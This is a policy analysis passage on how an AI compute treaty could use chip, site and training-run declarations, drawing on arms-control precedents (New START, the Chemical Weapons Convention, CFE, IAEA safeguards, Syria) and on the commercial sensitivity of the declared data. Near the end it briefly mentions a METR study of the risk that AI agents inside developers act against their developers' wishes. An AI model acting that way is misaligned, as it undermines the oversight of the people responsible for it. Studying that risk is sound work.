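New START is a better model for declaring chips than for declaring training runs, because a chip, like a missile, is a lasting object with a serial number, a location and an owner. If the invented country with a million H100-equivalents copied New START, its government would send the other party a list of its forty data centers, with the coordinates of each and the type and identifier of every chip inside. It would also report when chips arrived or left, open some sites to inspectors, and publish only the national total.

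New START's 25,000 notices over 12 years work out to a little more than one a year for each launcher and bomber. At the same rate, a million AI chips would produce over a million notices a year. Computers could process that many, but no delegation could discuss them all, so the parties would probably report shipments or whole server racks and look up individual chips only when they found a discrepancy.

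Training runs are harder to fit into this kind of system because they are events. Under New START, an inspector could check last month's database entry by lifting a missile's nose cone and counting the warheads. When a training run ends, the chips look exactly as they did before, and only the developer's records and the finished model show what happened.

New START did cover one kind of event, the test flight. Under Article IX, the parties exchanged telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. A commission that wanted records of training runs would be asking for more than this, because each side chose which of its own launches to share and neither needed the recordings to check the three limits. Training runs are also harder to observe than launches. The United States can see a Russian missile launch from space, but a large training run looks from outside much like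 any other heavy use of a data center.

Another difference is that the missiles belonged to the two countries' armed forces, so each government could compile its database by giving orders. For AI, each government would have to collect the information from companies, which may not want to provide it and would worry about competitors seeing it as well as the foreign government. A count of chips at each data center could help one cloud provider compete with another, whereas knowing how many missiles stood at each base would not have helped Boeing, which built the land-based Minuteman, take business from Lockheed, which built the submarine-based Trident. New START's negotiators never had to consider this, so the treaty offers little guidance on protecting commercial secrets. Its ban on publishing coordinates and identifiers is a useful start, but it kept the data only from the public, and the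 other government still received it.

The biggest gap may be in experience. When American and Russian officials began exchanging New START data, their countries had been inspecting each other's missile sites since 1988. China had no part in either START treaty. Liang reports that after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador repeated that the country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Xi did not offer to exchange data, however. China does declare its chemical plants under a multilateral treaty, so declarations are not new to it. But even a list of forty data centers and their chip counts would be more than the United States and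 China have told each other about their missiles.

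## What totals and detailed declarations revealed in other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which China declares its chemical plants, resembles a possible AI agreement because most of what it covers belongs to private companies making ordinary products. The treaty bans chemical weapons but allows trade in many of their ingredients. One precursor of nitrogen mustard gas is used in shampoo and household cleaners, according to *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. Governments file both national totals and records of individual plants, often for the same chemicals, so it is possible to compare how useful each has been.

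### Two declarations for the same chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry often makes in bulk. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a government reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, with the trade figures broken down by partner country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the total covers only production and trade.

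The government also files a separate declaration for each plant site that handles more than a set amount. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the site's name, owner and address, the production capacity of each plant, the quantity of each chemical, and the purpose. At least 60 days before each year begins, the government must also declare how much the site expects to make and when. The Schedule 3 rules, in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, are looser and let the government report a site's output as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

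| Chemical | Yearly amount that requires a site declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

In Britain, far more organizations fall below these thresholds than above them. A national authority in the energy ministry collects data from about 350 organizations a year. The law requires them to respond and to admit inspectors. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), nine organizations made Schedule 2 site declarations in 2025 and none made Schedule 3 declarations, while 253 reported smaller amounts that went into the national totals.

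So a total can cover activity that site records miss. If an AI treaty required a declaration for every data center with more than 10,000 chips, the commission could subtract the chips declared at those sites from the national total to learn how many were in smaller data centers.

### How inspectors use the plant records

The site declarations give inspectors a list of places to choose from. The OPCW (2025) reports that governments had declared 5,502 facilities at the end of 2024, and that 5,072 of them were large enough to inspect. Most of these make organic chemicals that are on none of the three lists, but their equipment could be used to make weapons.

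The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored, the plant's capacity and how easily its owner could convert it. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 sites, the OPCW uses software that picks at random, with some weight given to geography and to what the OPCW knows about each site. The government gets 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than a day.

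At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors compare the production records with the declaration. They can check where raw materials arrive, follow the pipes to the reaction vessels, and examine the waste. They also take samples to test for listed chemicals that the government has not declared. If a plant can make 500 tonnes of a precursor but declares only 50, its deliveries and waste should match the smaller figure. If they don't, the inspectors are already at the plant they need to investigate.

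The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Each recommendation concerned a particular plant whose owner could supply the information. Three more plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because their declarations contained errors. None of these findings suggests a weapons program.

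*OPCW inspection guidance 2016* (2016), British advice to companies, says these visits mainly aim to check that a site's declaration is accurate. A secret plant would never be on the list from which the OPCW chooses sites to visit. The treaty lets a government demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared places, but no government asked for one in 2024.

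### When exporter and importer disagree

If one treaty member exports a chemical to another, the shipment should appear in both countries' national totals. The OPCW compares the two figures and writes to both governments if the difference is larger than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

The figures usually do not match. In the declarations for 2023, the latest year for which the OPCW has published a count, 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold, or 70 percent, did not match. The mismatches involved 89 countries. The rate was almost the same for 2019, for which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 mismatches out of 817, or 71 percent.

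Most of the known causes of transfer discrepancies are mundane. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing mistakes, liters entered as kilograms, and tonnes confused with kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" may mean fifteen hundred tonnes or one and a half, depending on whether the country uses a comma as the decimal point. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces two mismatches, one in each year. Exporters sometimes name a country that the cargo only passed through, and a government may not know what has moved through its free port.

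Other mismatches come from counting rules. In the OPCW's example, the exporting government counts any mixture containing more than 10 percent of a chemical, while the importing government counts only mixtures above 30 percent. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21, and both have followed the rules. In another example, a country declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares imports of 2.6, because the exporting government left out traders who had each shipped less than a tonne.

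The guidance also gives an example of a discrepancy that is reduced but not fully explained. Country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a chemical to Country B, which declares only 20. Country A then finds in its records that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. This correction lowers its export figure to 35 tonnes and the gap between the two declarations from 35 tonnes to 15. Since 15 tonnes is below the threshold, the OPCW no longer treats the gap as a discrepancy, although nobody has found out where those 15 tonnes went.

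With so many innocent mismatches, a new one is very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one transfer in a thousand hides a diversion to a weapons program, and a diversion always produces a mismatch. If 70 percent of honest transfers also produce one, the chance that any given mismatch hides a diversion is:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.7) ≈ 0.0014

That is 0.14 percent, compared with 0.1 percent before anyone looked at the figures. To learn more, officials have to check the invoices and customs forms for individual shipments, which the totals leave out.

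An AI commission could compare chip exports and imports in the same way, and should get better results because every advanced chip could have a serial number, whereas one tonne of a chemical is much like another. If the exporter declared 60,000 chips and the importer 50,000, the two governments could compare lists and identify the missing 10,000. Without serial numbers, they would probably also argue over whether December shipments explained the gap. They would still need to agree on how to treat chips that cross several borders, since a chip made in Taiwan may go into a server in Mexico before it reaches its buyer.

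Trade is also the easiest part of a national total to check, because another country reports the same shipment. No other country reports how much of a chemical a country produced, or how much computing its chips did last quarter. With no second report to compare, an AI commission shouldn't take the absence of mismatches as a sign that these figures are right.

The OPCW also has to wait for its data. Annual declarations are due 90 days after the year ends, and only 68 of the 88 governments that declared activities for 2023 filed on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). On a similar schedule, an AI developer could start and finish a large training run before the commission had compared any of the declared figures.

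### 150,000 soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in Central Europe. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks stalled over a troop total.

The West wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops to about 700,000 in the two Germanys, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries. The East accepted that goal in 1978, on condition that the West accept its figures. The negotiators had to agree on how many soldiers were already there to work out how many each alliance had to remove. The East declared 805,000 for January 1976, but Western governments estimated over 150,000 more (Brady 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The Warsaw Pact had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by the Eastern figure and more than 260,000 by the Western one.

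In March 1978 both sides split their totals into smaller parts. The breakdown showed that the gap was largest in the Soviet and Polish forces, but it was too coarse to show which units the two sides were counting differently. When they exchanged new figures in 1980, the gap was again about 150,000.

Brady suggests that the counting rules may have caused the discrepancy. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people who did jobs that armies normally give to ground forces. The West might therefore have counted a uniformed soldier assigned to a construction project when the East did not. If so, neither side was necessarily lying, but nobody could test this explanation with totals alone.

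The West therefore asked for figures for each division. The Eastern delegates replied that the West was using the dispute to find out how the Warsaw Pact organized its armies. They added, correctly, that the West couldn't promise that divisional figures would settle the matter. But the East was asking the West to sign a treaty based on a number the West believed was wrong by nearly a sixth.

In December 1985 NATO offered to go ahead without agreed figures if the East would accept inspections, but the talks ended in February 1989 with no treaty. Besides the figures, the two alliances had disagreed about inspections and about whether to set a ceiling for each country, and a perfect head count would not have settled either question.

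Negotiators on AI could easily end up in the same position. If the invented country certified 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the other government's intelligence agencies estimated 1,190,000, the commission wouldn't know whether the extra 190,000 were in a hidden data center, were in a warehouse waiting to be installed, or didn't exist. It would ask for a breakdown, and the invented country would have the same reasons to refuse as the Warsaw Pact had. Negotiators should agree on a breakdown before anyone submits a total, when asking for one doesn't sound like an accusation.

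### The Soviet data books of 1990

Negotiators did get unit-by-unit data in the next treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, armored combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. On 18 November 1990, the day before 22 countries signed it in Paris, their delegates met in Vienna's Hofburg Palace to exchange books describing military units and the weapons they held. They laid the books out on long tables and collected each other's. An American negotiator remembered the "aura of a bazaar", according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

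Within days, Western officials suspected that the Soviet Union had left a great deal out of its declaration. They could compare the declaration with the figures the Soviets had given in 1988 and with their own estimates.

| Soviet weapons west of the Urals | July 1988 | August 1990 | 18 November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
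| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |

The Soviet Union's declared holdings in these three categories had fallen by 55 percent in just over two years. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons were unaccounted for, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks.

Soviet diplomats said the army had moved the weapons. It had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had already described the transfers in a letter to the US secretary of state, James Baker, five weeks before the signing, and the letter's figures matched the Soviet data book. According to FAS, American intelligence agencies revised their estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 weapons in January 1991, and that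 part of the dispute subsided.

The detailed declaration did not resolve this by itself. The Americans also needed the earlier figures, Shevardnadze's account of where the weapons had gone, and their own intelligence. A Soviet total alone would have caused the same alarm, since it would have shown the fall from 41,580 tanks to 20,694. But the detailed declaration gave the Americans specific claims to check against each new piece of evidence, which the negotiators in the MBFR talks never had. The politics had also changed, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty and was withdrawing the forces anyway.

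The data books were more directly useful in a second dispute. They recorded that the Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and given more army weapons to a new coastal defense force. Soviet officials argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units. The Western governments could specify the weapons in dispute as 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. If Moscow had declared only a total that excluded those weapons, Western governments would have had to discover the transfer some other way.

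James Woolsey, the American negotiator, told the Soviet defense minister that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body". Bush held the treaty back from the Senate. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed that the weapons could stay with the navy but would count toward Soviet limits, and promised to reduce an equal number elsewhere. It also pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 of the tanks east of the Urals, along with other weapons, in a way that satellites could observe.

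A government could use a maneuver similar to the Soviet one under an AI treaty. It could meet a limit on civilian chips by transferring a data center to its defense ministry, or meet a limit on chips within its borders by moving them abroad. The new total would be correct in both cases. A site-by-site declaration would at least show that a data center listed in March was missing in September, and the commission could ask what had happened to it.

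Moving the weapons also reduced the number of units open to inspection, from about 1,500 before the Soviet Union's last revisions to fewer than 1,000 afterward. Inspectors can use detailed data to choose where to go only if the treaty still covers those places.

### Iraq's accounts before 1991

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has some of the most detailed accounts in arms control. States with full safeguards agreements report their nuclear material by facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the main document, an itemized list of all the material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and exact location. The agency uses these lists to draw up a balance:

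Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150 and ships 130. It should end with 420. If inspectors measure 418.5, 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly what a country would need for one bomb. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error equals that amount. Compute accounting has the same weakness at a big data center, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of compute.

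Iraq had a different problem. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted full safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in the recorded locations.

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN resolution gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They found a large program to enrich uranium, with giant electromagnets at one site and experimental centrifuges at others, as well as work on the design of a bomb. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered. The program used uranium that Iraq had never declared, so even an error-free fuel balance at every declared facility would not have revealed it.

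The inspectors had been doing the job governments gave them. Before 1991, safeguards in practice concentrated on whether a country had diverted declared material, and inspectors normally went only to agreed points at declared sites. American intelligence agencies had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they had also largely missed the electromagnets, which an Iraqi defector helped reveal after the war.

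North Korea provides a more encouraging example from the following year. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA laboratories analyzed samples from the plant and found signs that it had done so several times. American satellite images then pointed to two places that might hold the waste, but North Korea refused the agency's demand to see them. The agency caught the lie partly because North Korea had given an account specific enough for the samples to contradict, but it did not establish how much plutonium the country had.

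The IAEA changed its methods after these cases. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol, approved in 1997, under which they declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. Krawec writes that the agency now compares what states report with what inspectors collect and with material from other sources, including news reports and other governments. Software gathers open-source material for one of its databases twice a day, and analysts check the results.

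Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI from sources such as company announcements, patents and shipping information. She is less hopeful about getting companies to list all the hardware in each data center, because that would need an authority with the power to demand it. A commission worried about hidden sites may do better to start with the database, since a secret data center won't be in the hardware declaration, but the database could include a contractor's advertisement for electricians to work on it.

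### Syria's 20 amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, along with the facilities where it had made and stored weapons. Foreign ships took most of the chemicals away, and other countries helped destroy them.

The OPCW compared the details of Syria's declaration with documents, interviews and samples, and found many discrepancies. By the end of 2024 it had raised 26 issues with the government. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. If Syria had declared only a tonnage, the matter might have looked nearly closed once that tonnage was gone.

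Only seven of the 26 issues had been resolved. Some of the others concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. At a research center in Barzah, for example, inspectors had detected a listed chemical in 2018. They raised it again during a visit in November 2024 and received no new technical information. The detailed declaration had helped inspectors decide what to ask, but they could not make the government answer.

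After President Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. The OPCW (2026) has since obtained more evidence that his government concealed the extent of the program. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs that none of the earlier declarations had listed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Three months later Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile from the same program, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

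Those bombs still existed after July 2023, when the OPCW confirmed that the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in the world had been destroyed, bringing the total to 100 percent. The figure was accurate because it was a percentage of what governments had declared. Similarly, an AI commission that had accounted for every declared chip-hour could not claim to have accounted for undeclared ones.

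Syria also shows how long suspicion can last without proof. The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration for more than ten years, and inspectors got proper access only after the government fell. A commission can tolerate an unresolved question about old bombs for years, though with some discomfort. But if it suspects a developer of training a prohibited model, the developer could finish that model and train several more before the commission gets an answer.

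### Where the comparison with AI fails

These treaties deal with materials that leave traces. A chemist may find a banned substance in a plant's drain long after production stopped, and a few particles of uranium can reveal enrichment. A finished training run leaves no such trace on the chips, so an AI treaty commission has to learn from records and instruments much of what the OPCW learns from samples.

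Inside a declared site, a chemical inspector also has an advantage over an AI inspector. Making sarin takes particular ingredients and precautions, which would be hard to explain in a factory that is supposed to make shampoo. An illegal training run can use the same chips, cables and staff as a legal one in the next row of racks. The nearest equivalent of a plant declaration for AI is a list of data centers with their chip counts. An AI inspector could use it to find the right building, but would have more left to find out once inside.

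In other respects the AI commission would have an easier job. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, covering about 4 percent of the facilities it could have visited. The same number would allow five visits a year to each of the invented country's forty data centers. Large data centers also need more electricity than most chemical plants, and their chips come from very few manufacturers. Almost no country can make its own advanced chips, whereas Iraq could find its own uranium. To equip a secret site, a government would have to divert chips from a supply chain that others can watch, or build its own. China is building its own, so sales records from TSMC and Nvidia will cover less of its chip stock as its chipmakers grow.

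## What competitors could learn from declared data

Competitors can already estimate a developer's chip count fairly well, so an exact figure would help them only a little, but they could start using its training code the same week they got it. They would see the chip count or the code only if a government published the declaration, someone leaked it, or officials on the other side passed it to their own companies.

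### Chips and sites

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates how much capacity the largest American developers use. These are the figures for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
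| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Rivals would learn little about SpaceXAI from an exact count, because the estimated range is already narrow, from 10 percent below the central estimate to 14 percent above it. They would learn more about Google and Meta, because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses. They would also learn whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing capacity, which they can't determine from the estimates.

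Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) are largely estimated from electrical power and spending. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts between chips using their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the numbers would be somewhat different under a treaty that used 16-bit arithmetic.

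Some AI companies know more about their competitors' chips than Epoch AI does, because they rent chips to them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, partly from Google and Microsoft, which also develop models, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. With a full count of Anthropic's chips, Google could also work out how much Anthropic rents from other companies, which would be useful to know before renewing a contract.

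A chip count can also reveal the price a company pays for computing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that were rent, it would pay for 2.3 million H100-equivalents at about $2 an hour each, or 3.1 million at about $1.50. A rival that knew the exact count could tell which price was closer, and so how good a deal Anthropic had negotiated.

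Many of the largest sites are already publicly known. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Amanda Liang, DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 large AI data centers, with about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. By 18 November, Epoch AI's list had grown to 96, of which 76 were operating (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*, 2026). A complete declaration would add many smaller sites and could show competitors where a company was expanding and where it had secured electricity. They could learn much of this from building permits, but more slowly.

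### Training runs

The size of a training run is more valuable to competitors than the number of chips, because they can compare it with the finished model. Suppose Developer B needed 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and then learns that Developer C trained an equally good one with 1.7 × 10²⁶. B still doesn't know how C did it, but knowing that a method twice as efficient exists may be enough for B's researchers to start looking for it.

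Developers used to publish such details. IFP points out that in 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training method and data of GPT-3. When OpenAI released GPT-4 three years later, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Companies that let anyone download their models have been more open. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s.

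The dates of a training run are much more useful to competitors before the model goes on sale than after. If Developer A has to register a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP before starting it, Developer B can guess when A's next model will appear and launch its own model or cut its prices first. Advance notice, which MIRI's draft treaty requires, is therefore harder on developers than a report filed six months later, but that report would come too late to stop an illegal run.

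The split of computing between training and serving users would show competitors how a company's business is doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Half of its December capacity is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,150 users if it has around a billion. A rival that received the exact split every quarter could track this ratio, estimate what each user costs OpenAI, and notice when OpenAI was running short of capacity.

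A declaration that separated experiments by type would be even more sensitive, because competitors could see which methods a company was prioritizing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A commission checking a limit on the size of runs doesn't need that breakdown and could accept a single figure for all the small experiments.

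### Code and data

Suppose Developer C's code trains a given model with 20 percent less computing than anyone else's. If that code leaked to Developer A, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents, A could do work that would otherwise require 625,000. A would gain the equivalent of 125,000 more chips, and C could not undo the leak.

Training data is valuable for a similar reason, since a competitor could copy the mixture of sources or approach the same publishers for licenses. It can also expose a developer to lawsuits from copyright holders. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes broad categories and main sources, which would not be enough for a rival to rebuild the dataset.

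### When a total gives a company away

A national total can reveal information about individual companies, because each company can subtract its own figure. In the invented country, Developer B subtracts its own 350,000 H100-equivalents from the total of 1,000,000 and learns that A has at most 650,000. A has 500,000, so B's upper limit is 30 percent above the true figure. If A and B were the country's only developers, the total would be 850,000 and B could calculate A's figure exactly.

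Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish totals such as the sales of an industry with three firms. Many use a dominance rule, under which they withhold a total if the *n* largest contributors account for more than *k* percent of it. A and B together hold 85 percent of the invented country's chips, so an office that set *n* at 2 and *k* at 80 would withhold the total, while one that set *n* at 1 and *k* at 75 would publish it.

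The p-percent rule measures the danger more directly. The office withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within *p* percent:

(total − largest − second largest) ÷ largest < *p* ÷ 100

The office tests the second-largest contributor because, of the largest contributor's competitors, it can subtract the most from the total. In the invented country, the left side is 150,000 ÷ 500,000, or 30 percent. With *p* set at 10, the office would publish the total.

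That calculation assumes B knows nothing about C and D. If B can estimate their holdings to within 30 percent, it knows they have between 105,000 and 195,000 chips together, so A must have between 455,000 and 545,000. B can then estimate A's holdings to within 9 percent, and the total no longer passes the rule at 10 percent. Some offices use a version of the rule that accounts for such prior knowledge. An AI treaty would need that version, given how much Epoch AI already publishes.

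A national total would reveal less about the real American developers because there are more of them and they are closer in size. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five add up to 6,127,000 H100-equivalents. If the government certified that total, Google DeepMind could subtract its own 1,583,000 and conclude that OpenAI had at most 4,544,000, which is 161 percent above Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI. If DeepMind also subtracted the low end of Epoch AI's range for each of the other three, the limit would fall to 2,545,000, but that is still higher than the top of the range Epoch AI already publishes for OpenAI.

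A real American total would cover many more owners than the invented country's, and no single company would dominate it as A does. Ownership is still concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Outsiders know much less about how Chinese companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives separate figures for the big American owners but groups Chinese customers together. Only three of the 60 or so sites in Liang's report were in China. Estimates do exist for particular sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site. Company records would therefore give competitors more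 new information about Chinese developers than about American ones. Beijing would have to run the p-percent test itself, since nobody outside has the figures.

A total that is safe on its own can reveal a company's holdings if the government breaks it down by chip type or declares it repeatedly. A national figure for Nvidia chips would reveal little about any one company because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia has a relatively diverse customer base. But Amazon has kept most of its Trainium chips in its own data centers, so a national figure for Trainium would be close to a company record. Repeated totals can reveal a company's growth when no other company is growing. If the invented country's total rises by 120,000 chips in a quarter and newspapers report only one large data center opening, competitors know roughly how many chips went into it.

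A government that must declare a figure to a commission can't withhold it or merge it with another, as a statistical office can when a figure might reveal a company's data. But it could send the commission the exact number and publish a rounded one, or publish nothing.

Competition authorities also have reason to care about declared data, because companies that know each other's capacity may compete less. For many years American antitrust officials told health care companies that they could safely exchange price and cost data through an outside body if the data were over three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none made up more than 25 percent of any figure. Lawyers in other industries followed the same guide until the government withdrew it in 2023. The invented country would have failed the tests for both the number of companies and the largest share. The five American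 developers would have narrowly failed the share test, because OpenAI accounts for 28 percent of their total.

### What Anthropic withheld in November 2026

A recent dispute over Anthropic's internal data shows how one developer behaves when outsiders want to publish what they have seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to. The list includes measurements from training, the computing power used for training in each domain, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff.

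Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. But readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," according to a passage from the assessment quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

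A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and said the company continues to assess this trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and gave the company until 11 December to provide a confidential copy.

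A treaty commission would be closer to the committee's position than to METR's. METR worked by agreement with Anthropic, which could turn down individual requests and edit the result. A commission that let companies do this could not check much.

Still, the episode is weak evidence about chip counts. METR saw far more than a commission would need to check a cap on chips, or even the size of a run. Anthropic also seems to guard some subjects more closely than others. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four companies' further redactions was important to its conclusions. The companies apparently accepted publicity about the risks of their agents, but Anthropic objected when the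 subject was how it makes faster progress.

IFP takes the opposite view from Anthropic. It wants developers to publish a long list of facts about automated research, including how they divide their computing between tasks and what data they train on, and it considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable". IFP argues that publishing facts about the industry as a whole would change little, because leading developers in the United States and China probably know the general technical trends already. For facts about a particular company's activities, it argues that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm.

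The first argument is convincing within its scope, but a compliance declaration consists mostly of facts about particular companies. The second is that disclosure could hurt a company but the benefit is worth it. IFP also makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies don't yet understand, and Anthropic would probably say that what it removed falls under this exception.

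IFP wants developers to publish this information voluntarily, and would have the law require public disclosure only of information about managing risks. That limits how far supporters of company records can rely on its argument, because a treaty declaration would have to be compulsory. But IFP is talking about making the information public to the whole world. A developer that could tolerate that should find it easier to send the same facts to a commission that kept them confidential.

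### Chemical makers and drug makers

Two other industries had to decide whether to accept declarations and foreign inspectors, and they responded differently. American chemical makers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade association advised the negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections to find out what inspectors would need to see. The companies also had sales to protect, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association warned the Senate in 1997 that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year.

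The convention's confidentiality annex addresses some of the companies' fears. Governments mark how sensitive each piece of information is, and the OPCW must handle it accordingly. Staff may see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The head of the organization must investigate breaches, and a special commission can settle disputes between governments. In the United States, a 1998 law also exempts companies' confidential filings from freedom of information requests.

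Other governments could still see plant data under these rules, because the annex entitles every member state to receive the others' declarations as long as it protects them too. Chemical makers could accept this because a declaration gives a plant's products, capacity and output, but not the temperatures, catalysts and other details that make one company's process cheaper than another's.

Drug makers had more to lose from a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspections. Governments began negotiating the protocol in 1995 and by 2001 had a draft that would require states to declare certain laboratories and production plants and accept occasional random visits. The American drug industry would accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits. Its companies feared that visitors would learn about unannounced products or take a production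 strain, the specially bred microbe that makes a drug. A competitor could grow as much of the strain as it wanted from a few cells.

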